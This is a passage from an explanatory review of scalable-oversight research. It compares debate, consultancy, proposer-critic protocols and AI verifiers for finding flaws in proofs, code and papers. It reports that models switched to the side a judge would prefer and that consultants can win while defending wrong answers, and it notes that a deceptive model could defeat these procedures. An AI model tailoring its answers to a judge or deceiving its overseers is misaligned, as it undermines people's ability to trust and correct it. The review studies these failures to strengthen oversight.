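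To test for giveaways, the experimenter can show a judge pairs of plans without the clinic's requirements and ask which is sound. A judge who guesses on 400 pairs will nearly always score between 45% and 55%. As with multiple-choice questions, a higher score may come from good reasoning instead of giveaways, since anyone can see that 80 hours don't fit into a weekend. A simple classifier that sees only length and formatting should score near chance whatever the flaw.

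The NYU pilots suggest also checking that the wrong answer can fool someone when a speaker defends it. If it never does, debate has no mistakes to correct. But keeping only the answers that fooled a particular judge makes that judge look worse than it is. Recchia and colleagues chose the buggy programs in one collection because GPT-4 had missed the bugs, so GPT-4's failures on those programs are little evidence of how often it misses bugs in general. An experimenter who selects wrong answers this way should test a different judge from the one used to select them.

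## Giving each speaker a fixed side to argue

An experimenter who has a right answer and a wrong one can tell each speaker which to defend. If the judge gives answer A a probability of *p* after the debate, the speaker defending A scores *p* and the speaker defending B scores 1 − *p*. The two scores always add up to 1, which makes the debate a constant-sum game. A speaker can gain only at the other's expense, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

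In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, so the judge's confidence in two opposing answers can add up to more than 100%. A commenter on *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) gives the example of arguing that the square root of 3 is rational and, separately, that it is irrational. A judge who can't do the math might find each argument 80% convincing on its own, but in a debate would have to divide 100% between them.

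Fixed sides also let the experimenter have a consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time. The table uses three invented judges to show why this is useful. In the last column, the consultant picks its own side and is right 84% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy when the consultant is right 50% of the time | Accuracy when the consultant is right 84% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 50% | 84% |
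| Accepts 90% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones | 65% | 82% |
| Accepts 90% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones | 85% | 88% |

When the consultant is usually right, a judge who always believes the consultant scores higher than one who is slightly discerning, and only four points lower than the best judge. When the consultant is right half the time, the same judges' scores differ widely. One of the researchers behind the 50/50 design gave a similar reason for it in reply to Roger, saying that it is easier to see what a procedure adds when the consultant's side gives the judge no information about the answer.

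### What assigned sides cost

When the experimenter assigns the sides, one speaker has to defend a wrong answer, often knowing it is wrong. Models trained to be honest may do this badly, as they did in the NYU code pilots. Debate will then look better at exposing falsehoods than it would if the model defended them well.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how a model's own opinion affects its debating. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its position when the question was reworded. The models then debated both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own position. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own position as clearer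 and more relevant.

The difference in persuasiveness may have come partly from the judge. When the two sides spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same position in about 85% of debates on a given question, whoever defended it. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often when defending their own position, even if they argued no better for it.

Letting a model choose its side causes a different problem, because the model may choose the side the judge wants to hear. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, the model often switched to the side the judge would prefer. It rarely switched without that description.

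### Nine tasks with assigned and open roles

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared assigned roles, in which the experimenter chooses the side a speaker argues, with open roles, in which the speaker chooses. Every task had two answers. The models they used are now several generations old, but the experiment remains the broadest comparison of the two arrangements.

| Type of task | Question sets | Hidden from the judge |
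|---|---|---|
| Reading | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation | The text |
| Text only | MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, grade-school math, PrOntoQA logic puzzles | Nothing |
| Text and images | MMMU (college-level questions) | Nothing |

The study used 128 questions from each set. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultants, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Each debate had three rounds, and for each speech Gemini wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, it argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

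With assigned roles, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it had little or no advantage over an unaided judge on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. On the reading tasks, debate beat unaided judging for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though all the judges did best when they could read the text themselves. For the text-only tasks, Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma may have been too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

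Most changes to the format made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and about as well when the debaters wrote one draft as when they wrote four. It also didn't matter much whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn. The lack of improvement from extra rounds suggests that the judges weren't learning much from the rebuttals.

A closer look at 24 mistaken verdicts by the strongest judge suggests why they didn't. On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 mistakes came from the judge's faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't make use of it. On TruthfulQA, half of the 12 mistakes involved an ambiguous question that the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted in its own favor.

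Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations for the open roles. For open consultancy, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the consultancies in which it had defended the same answer. Its direct answers were right 88% of the time on the reading tasks, 84% on the text-only tasks and 71% on the questions with images. For open debate, they marked the speaker defending Gemini's preferred answer as the protagonist, and the opponent still had to argue the other side.

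In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a consultant on these verdicts would reward its mistakes as much as its correct answers. Judges in open debate were slightly less accurate than those in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy still had the higher overall accuracy on the reading tasks, because the consultant was right 88% of the time and judges nearly always agreed with it.

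Judges were also easier to mislead when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because models choose wrong answers mostly on hard questions, while assigned wrong answers are spread over easy and hard questions alike. If so, assigned roles make consultants argue for wrong answers too often (half the time), but also make those answers too easy to catch.

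### The case for letting the consultant choose

Roger argues that researchers should use open consultancy as the baseline for debate, and proposes a more demanding version than the one Kenton's group tested. The consultant chooses which side to defend, and training rewards it according to how likely the judge thinks that side is to be right. After training, the side it chooses is the final answer. If the truth is easier to defend convincingly, even a deceptive model will learn to choose it, because that earns the most reward.

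Such a consultant could do better than a debate if judges are erratic. Suppose the best argument for a right answer has an average convincingness score of 0.52, the best argument for a wrong one averages 0.50, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. A debate compares the two arguments, so the right answer wins only about 53% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the random variation should always choose the right answer, because it scores slightly higher on average. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows one of Roger's models. It assumes that hearing two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger concedes is unrealistic.

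An open consultant, who chooses which side to argue, can also work out the answer before choosing. If the question depends on a long calculation, the consultant can do it in front of the judge and defend the result. A speaker with an assigned side has little reason to do this, since the calculation may support the other side.

The commenter with the square-root example objected that debate works because the judge can compare the arguments. When the judge hears only one side, nothing guarantees that the truth is more convincing. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, a trained open consultant will pick it, while assigned consultancy would still have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time. Another reply pointed out that training through debate could also teach a model to choose its answer, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted this and gave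 trained open consultancy a 70% chance of beating debate on QuALITY and a 50% chance on GPQA.

The results from Kenton and colleagues don't settle the argument. Their consultants weren't trained to be convincing, and they defended the answers the model thought were right rather than the ones easiest to defend. The study also compared right and wrong choices across different questions, while Roger's argument depends on how convincing the right and wrong answers to the same question are.

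### What judge accuracy leaves out

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare debate with consultancy. When consultants are assigned sides, debate may win only because its judges hear both sides, while consultancy judges hear just the wrong side half the time. When consultants choose their own side, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how truthful current models are.

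To show the second problem, they imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school math problems, so OpenTrust would give a judge more than 90% accuracy on those problems with no oversight.

Their alternative measures how much better a speaker does by defending the truth:

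agent score difference = log(*p*<sub>right</sub>) − log(*p*<sub>wrong</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>right</sub> and *p*<sub>wrong</sub> are the probabilities the judge gives the speaker's answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. This judge sides with the consultant both times, so their accuracy in assigned consultancy is 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy doesn't show that the consultant still earns more by defending the right answer.

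In a simultaneous debate between two copies of a model, the two probabilities must add up to 1, because the judge reads the same debate whichever copy is being scored. A *p*<sub>right</sub> of 0.8 then means a *p*<sub>wrong</sub> of 0.2 and a log difference of 1.39. The new measure is equivalent to scoring the judge for this kind of debate but not for consultancy, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject the usual comparison.

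One experiment measured speakers' incentive to be truthful on 100 math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave the strongest incentive. Consultancy did worse than two baselines. In one, the judge answered alone and the speaker scored by agreeing with the judge. In the other, the judge read a one-sided argument but couldn't ask questions. The researchers suspect that conversation may have given consultants more opportunity to mislead the judge, but results from one weak judge and 100 questions are only suggestive.

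Agent score difference removes the need to decide how often a consultant should be wrong. But it still requires the same speaker to defend both a right and a wrong answer, so an experimenter using it on an essay would first have to produce a wrong version of it.

### Judges who know the model is usually right

Ideally, a judge wouldn't know which answer the model prefers. Assigning sides can hide that preference, but with open roles the judge can defer to the model. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of people who could defer to an AI system. The system was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

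In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to the model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half had read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. This comparison wasn't one of the planned tests, so it needs repeating, though the result resembles the advantage of open debate that Kenton's group found with model judges.

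The second study gave people much more time. Its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also received questions written by the model to guide their research. That half got 73% right, compared with 74% for the other half. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

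*Confirmation bias* also reanalyzes the MMLU conversations from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to get the question right. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't, a simple strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

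A judge of free-form work can't easily avoid this bias. If the judge has to decide whether to approve a plan that a model wrote, the judge already knows which side the model will argue.

### A proposer and a critic

A free-form answer has no built-in opposite for a second speaker to defend. Elasky and colleagues replaced the two fixed sides with a proposer, which writes and defends an answer, and a critic, which reads the answer and decides whether to agree. Neither can change position later. The speakers can win or lose together, so the contest is no longer constant-sum, and neither has to defend something it believes is false.

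The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends the same answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than assigned consultancy. The judge here decides only whether one answer is correct, whereas in the group's February experiment judges assessed two competing proposers and did badly when both were wrong.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In each pairing below, the first model played both proposer and critic, and the second, weaker model was the judge. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking, according to a review of the transcripts.

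| Speakers / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
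| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two changes are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat the 7.3-point gain as the more reliable estimate, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. Debate reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 points in all three successful pairings.

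They explain the results with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

The first condition compares the critic with a judge who sees only the answer. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than this judge, so it had little to add. The speakers in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at finding them (they solved 60–74% of the problems but could classify 76–91% of answers correctly), so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to succeed.

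*When does debate help a weak judge* gives an example of a useful critique from a programming problem. The task asks for a tree, a branching diagram of *n* connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a request only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the real minimum and gave a case that would fail. With three points, the total must be at least 5, but the program would not reject a request for 3. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

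In another example, the judge didn't do this. The critic correctly pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that appeared to check this case but relied on a special rule that wasn't in the code. It then confidently dismissed the objection and reached the wrong verdict, even though it had been given a simple way to test the objection.

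Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, since both held in the three successes and neither held in the other two. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability could explain why both conditions held. Experimenters can still test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Testing the first requires a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.

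In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure for judging finished answers, with one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.

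### When the speakers mostly agree

A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so a critic who says "disagree" makes a definite claim. But a critic of an essay or plan may accept nearly everything in it and object only to what the proposer emphasized.

Suppose the clinic's plan for moving 40,000 patient records includes checking a random sample of 400 on Sunday. The critic accepts the schedule, the backup and the steps for returning to the old system, but wants a sample of 2,000. If the move damaged 40 records, a sample of 400 would have a 33% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 87% for a sample of 2,000. The proposer accepts these figures and replies that staff can repair 40 records during the week. The two models now agree about the facts but not about how much 40 damaged records matter.

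It isn't clear whether the proposer or the critic has won, because that depends on the claim in dispute. The critic wins if the claim is "the plan has no weaknesses", and the proposer wins if it is "the clinic can open on Monday". If the claim is "a sample of 400 is large enough", the answer depends on what the clinic can tolerate. Whoever words the claim can largely decide the result, even if neither model says anything false. In a fixed-option task, the experimenter has already worded the dispute by writing two incompatible answers.

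In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models start with different answers to a hard exam question. In each round, they identify the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and either model may then switch to the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate with fixed sides.

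But much of the gain could have come from the models correcting each other. Leaving out rare cases in which the judge ignores both models, the judge's accuracy is roughly

P(the models agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(the judge then picks the right one)

The first term hardly depends on the judge, who nearly always accepts an answer both models support, even when it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either procedure. They used only questions on which one of the two starting answers was right. Their results are a reason to ask speakers to state the crux, but don't show that a weak judge can resolve it.

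Sometimes the crux is itself a matter of judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most oversight procedures break a difficult task into smaller ones and assume that one person can judge each of those clearly and correctly. In research, some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is to a conclusion, will still divide experts. Breaking up the task can still help if those questions are easier to judge than the original one. For the clinic, "How many damaged records can we tolerate on Monday?" is easier than "Is this a good plan?", and the doctors and nurses who use the records can answer it without understanding how the computer system works.

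## Finding flaws in a long output

When a judge compares two answers, the difference between them shows where to look, as with the altered copying speed in the clinic's plan. A judge with a single long output has no such hint and must read all of it without knowing how many flaws, if any, it contains.

Judging a long output involves three tasks that a two-option question doesn't separate: noticing that something is wrong, finding where, and deciding whether the flaw matters. Someone reviewing the clinic's plan might correctly sense that it can't be finished in a weekend, but blame the backup instead of the copying speed. Another reviewer might find a real but minor flaw, such as a misspelled heading, and reject a workable plan over it.

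### Recall, precision and length

Recall is the share of real flaws that a judge reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. A judge who objected to every sentence would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Length makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose a judge checks a proof one step at a time and wrongly flags 2% of the sound steps. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound proof of *n* steps is

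1 − 0.98ⁿ

For 50 steps, that is 64%. If the proof contains one flawed step, the judge will raise about one false alarm on average, so even if it also catches the real flaw, roughly half of the flaws it reports won't exist.

The judge can raise the threshold for flagging a step, but will then miss more real flaws. The table uses the signal-detection model with a *d*′ of 3, at which an unbiased judge gets 93% of verdicts on single steps right. At the same *d*′, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate catches 83% of flawed steps. The last two columns show the results when the judge sets the threshold to flag no more than 5% of sound proofs.

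| Steps in the proof | Sound proofs flagged at 2% per step | Rate per step needed to flag only 5% | Flawed steps caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.03% | 32% |

Real false alarms probably aren't independent. A judge who misunderstands a proof's notation may flag ten of its steps, so the same number of false alarms affects fewer sound proofs. But step-by-step checking does seem to cause problems in practice. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave AI judges three sets of grading instructions. The set that demanded strict step-by-step checking made the judges reject more correct proofs, and lowered the accuracy of one version of GPT-5.2 by 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that judges who work this way may overlook how the rest of the proof resolves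 an apparent problem in one step.

False alarms can also make a judge look better at detection than it is. If the same judge, with a 2% false-alarm rate, checks a 50-step proof with one flawed step, it will reject the proof 94% of the time. But 11 of those 94 percentage points come from cases where it missed the flaw and objected only to sound steps. A score that counts verdicts would treat these cases as successes.

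### The first model critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether a model could help people by describing flaws in a text. They trained models to criticize summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage. For example, one summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

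People who could see the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and most of what they reported came directly from the model. Recall couldn't be calculated because nobody knew how many flaws the summaries contained. In a second test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the intended flaws. Readers with the model's help found those flaws 50% more often, which is better evidence that the critiques improved recall.

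Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to generate an answer, to discriminate (say whether an answer has a flaw) and to critique (say what the flaw is). A model that discriminates better than it critiques can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without being able to explain why to a person. They made this comparison partly on simple tasks where a program could check the critique. For a wrong sum, for example, the model had to name an incorrect digit and give the right one.

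Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ability to point out flaws showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to tell whether an output was flawed. A warning that doesn't identify the flaw could still help an overseer choose which outputs to examine, but the overseer would have to find the flaw and judge how serious it is.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applied the same idea to programs in 2024. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code, caught substantially more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist.

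Raters recorded separately whether a critique included the planted bug, whether it covered all the clear and severe problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to include more real problems and more imaginary ones. The experimenters could adjust the balance between the two by generating many critiques and favoring those with more or fewer comments.

Teams of a human reviewer and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off, catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and inventing fewer. The reviewer started with the model's comments, often deleted some, and less often added new ones. The model found most of the bugs, and much of the reviewer's contribution was deleting bad comments.

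### Planted errors in policy papers

Models have since become much better at finding errors, at least those that experimenters plant. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark called CRED around a list of error types in policy evaluation, the branch of economics that estimates the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. AI had written 1,000 papers for their project, and paying experts to review them all would have cost too much, so they wanted to find out whether AI verifiers could check them.

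The benchmark's main test uses papers with one error each. About eighteen months before the September 2026 version, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. Catching a given share of the errors also became much cheaper, with the lowest cost of catching half of them falling about 90-fold in a year.

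Precision needs a separate test because a verifier could reach 99% recall by reporting a hundred problems in every paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether the reported problems were real. They ran this test on Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it, and not on the verifier that reached 99% recall. A newer model with higher recall could have better or worse precision.

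Recall fell when a paper contained two inserted errors, though this test covered only 18 of the 80 combinations of model and settings in the main benchmark. Perhaps a verifier searches less thoroughly after finding one serious problem, or the first problem interferes with its reading of the second. Either would be a concern for real papers, which can easily contain more than two errors. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable for deciding when a person could safely skip checking a paper.

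### Natural errors in proofs

Verifiers do much worse on difficult proofs with errors that the models made themselves. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Mathematicians marked each proof as valid or invalid, explained why, and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. They read every proof to the end because a minor slip often comes before the fatal error.

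An AI verifier then gave a verdict and its reasons. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if another model, given the experts' analysis, judged that the verifier's reasons agreed with it.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
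| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Requiring sound reasons lowered the share of correct rejections by an average of 12.3 points across all eleven verifiers. Some of the verifiers' apparent skill at detecting flaws therefore came from rejecting bad proofs for the wrong reason, as in the 50-step example.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In 94 of those 95 rejections, it misjudged how serious an issue was, treating a conventional omission or an equivalent way of writing something as a serious error. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted had faulty reasoning (66%) or structural problems such as an incomplete argument (22%). GPT-5.5 rarely made structural errors in its own proofs, so a model that can avoid an error may still miss it in someone else's work.

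The verifiers would fail less often on ordinary proofs than these figures suggest, because Kong and colleagues removed the proofs that were easy to judge. Newer models may also do better. Still, the errors were natural, and GPT-5.5 missed about a quarter of the invalid proofs even by the more generous count.

Having a verifier check the same output again helps less than one might expect. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on the experts' annotations and accepted a proof only if the verifier approved it in all eight readings. Compared with a single reading, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid ones accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The verifier mostly repeated the same mistakes, since with independent mistakes, eight readings would have caught nearly every invalid proof and accepted only about 19% of the valid ones.

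Changing the instructions can help more than repeating the reading. Naik and colleagues tested two leading models and four smaller ones on solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The smaller models were at most about ten points less accurate than the leading ones, but up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. They also accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it filled a gap with its own argument and treated that argument as part of the proof.

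Naik and colleagues used another model to search for better instructions. One set told the verifier to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial, so the verifier's tendency to fill gaps helped it find them. Together, twelve sets of instructions led the small model GPT-OSS-120B to identify all but three of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest set alone caught 108. However, the search had used those same 140 proofs, and some of the instructions made the verifier reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

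Voting recovered much of the precision. The verifier judged each proof twelve times under a mix of instructions, and the proof passed if at least eight verdicts were favorable. On one dataset, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B (the average of its accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs) from 75.5% to 85.2%, on a par with the leading models. The answer to the question in the paper's title therefore seems to be "often not," at least for competition problems. This is encouraging for oversight, where the judge is supposed to be the weaker party. But the experimenters needed human grades to choose the instructions and the voting threshold.

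Several of these failures come from not looking in the right place or not looking closely enough. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often made faulty inferences in their proofs but rejected the same inferences when shown them alone. A two-option question about such an inference would have made the models look competent, because they could judge it correctly in isolation.

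Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well a model locates flaws in *FaithSieve*, by asking it for the first step that makes a proof unreliable. When GPT-5.4 read a whole olympiad proof, it named the right step, or correctly found no error, 72% of the time. Splitting the proof into small parts and formally checking some of them raised this to 81%.

People may still be better than AI at finding flaws in research. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on an experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda. Toda found that, for papers on economic theory, AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but couldn't yet reliably replace human judgment in finding one. The CriticGPT teams divided the work in roughly the opposite way, with the model proposing flaws and a person checking them.

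### Flaws that don't matter

The number of flaws a verifier reports in real work can be alarming and hard to interpret. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. That total alone doesn't show how many of the discrepancies affect an article's conclusions.

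In a second exercise, the company Refine used several AI models to review 100 papers accepted by top economics journals, and a person then checked for serious errors, according to the report that Cowen quotes. The review found 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. A judge who rejected any paper with a flaw, without weighing how serious it was, would probably have rejected nearly all of them.

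Weighing a reported flaw can also show that it isn't one. According to a widely shared analysis from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them, as Durrett (2026) describes in *In defense of astrophysics*. The first alleged error was that a paper had mixed different calibrations to make its simulations match observations. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but was supported by evidence and wasn't an error. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration that specialists generally avoid.

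Torrey examined too few claims, and chose them too informally, to estimate precision. But the episode shows that poor precision burdens whoever has to check the accusations, because producing 872 of them now takes little effort, while refuting one can still take a specialist's time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents in economic theory, treats each of its verifier's findings as a lead for a person to investigate, and warns that the person sorting the leads can make mistakes too.

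Sometimes the verifier raises false alarms because the task description doesn't make clear what to judge. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested an AI auditor on programs that each performed one step of a larger scientific calculation. When the description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, sometimes objecting that one step didn't solve the entire problem. When the description named the step instead, it flagged 36.0%. But it also caught fewer of the flawed programs, with recall falling from 87.7% to 72.8%.

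Some apparent false alarms are correct. When Dong read the flags that the auditor had raised on supposedly clean reports and data, some pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. An experimenter who counts every objection to a "clean" output as a false alarm may be penalizing the judge for correct objections.

### From planted errors to real ones

A verifier that catches 99% of single planted errors should be good at catching similar errors in real papers. It would be strange if a model could spot a wrong statistical test only when an experimenter had planted it. But the 99% applies only to the kinds of error on CRED's list, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete. Nobody knows what proportion of the serious errors in real papers the list covers, or what proportion of the others the verifier would catch. If those figures were 80% and 30%, and the verifier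 still caught 99% of the listed kinds, its overall recall would be 85%.

The verifier reported at least one severe error in 842 of the project's 1,000 AI-written papers, according to the report that Cowen quotes. Without an answer key, there is no direct way to tell how many of those errors are real, or how many severe errors it missed in the other 158.

Planted errors may also be easier to find because they contradict the text around them. If an experimenter changes a figure in a table, the old figure may remain in the abstract. A natural error in the calculation tends to appear in the table, the abstract and the conclusion. Dong tested this difference on reports of computed results. In 49 reports, the numbers disagreed with the underlying files, and an automatic check that traced each number to its source caught them all. In another 25, the same wrong result appeared everywhere, and the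 check caught none. An AI auditor flagged 23 of these 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. So a model doesn't necessarily need a contradiction to find an error, although Dong constructed these errors too.

The same auditor did far worse on natural errors in ordinary code, in programs that had passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them but failed a larger hidden set. It caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but over eight readings it also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. In one comparison, telling the auditor to look for behavior that the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of defective programs it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56, though this probably also caused more false alarms.

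This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting errors, because the tasks also differed and the visible tests had already removed the easiest bugs. Some of the misses are also debatable. Two AI raters reviewed 57 defective programs that auditors from three model families had all missed, and agreed in 44 cases that the task description hadn't settled what the program should do. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors that are clearly wrong, but real work often contains decisions that the instructions left open, and someone still has to judge them.

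Even a collection of natural errors can make a judge look too good. Some of the programs used to test CriticGPT contained natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had noticed, and people generally found these easier to spot than the planted ones. The collection couldn't include bugs that nobody had noticed, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

Recall on planted errors is weaker evidence about omissions. An experimenter can plant an omission by deleting a passage, but the rest of the document may still reveal it. If the backup step is deleted from the clinic's plan, a later instruction to "restore the backup" will look odd. An author who never thought of making a backup wouldn't have written that instruction. To test this, an experimenter could ask someone to write a new plan without planning for a backup, instead of cutting that step from a finished one.

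Bad overall design is even harder to find. In mathematics, a wrong strategy eventually fails to prove the statement, which gives the verifier a definite error to find. Strategy errors accounted for only about 10% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted, although it isn't clear how many proofs with such errors it checked. A policy paper can have correct data and calculations yet address an unimportant question. In one comparison that Cowen quotes, AI-written economics papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not their execution, so catching every execution error would not remove most of that difference.

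There is a way to estimate recall on natural flaws without knowing how many there are. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two reviewers can do the same with flaws. If one finds *a* real flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then

total number of flaws ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

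Dong's test on faulty data lets us check the formula against a known total. Of 140 items with planted faults, an automatic validator flagged 92 and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so they had 45 in common. The formula estimates a total of 133, close to the true total of 140.

The estimate was good because the validator and the auditor found largely unrelated sets of flaws. Two copies of one model would probably find too many of the same flaws, so the formula would underestimate the total and overestimate how thorough both reviewers were. Pairing a model with a human expert would be better, provided that someone first removes the false alarms from both lists.

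## Scoring the judge when outputs are partly right

When a judge chooses between two options and exactly one is right, an experimenter can score the judge by counting correct verdicts, because picking A when B is right is as bad as picking B when A is right. But a judge who labels free-form outputs can make two different errors, accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. If most of the outputs are right, wrong acceptances have little effect on the count of correct verdicts.

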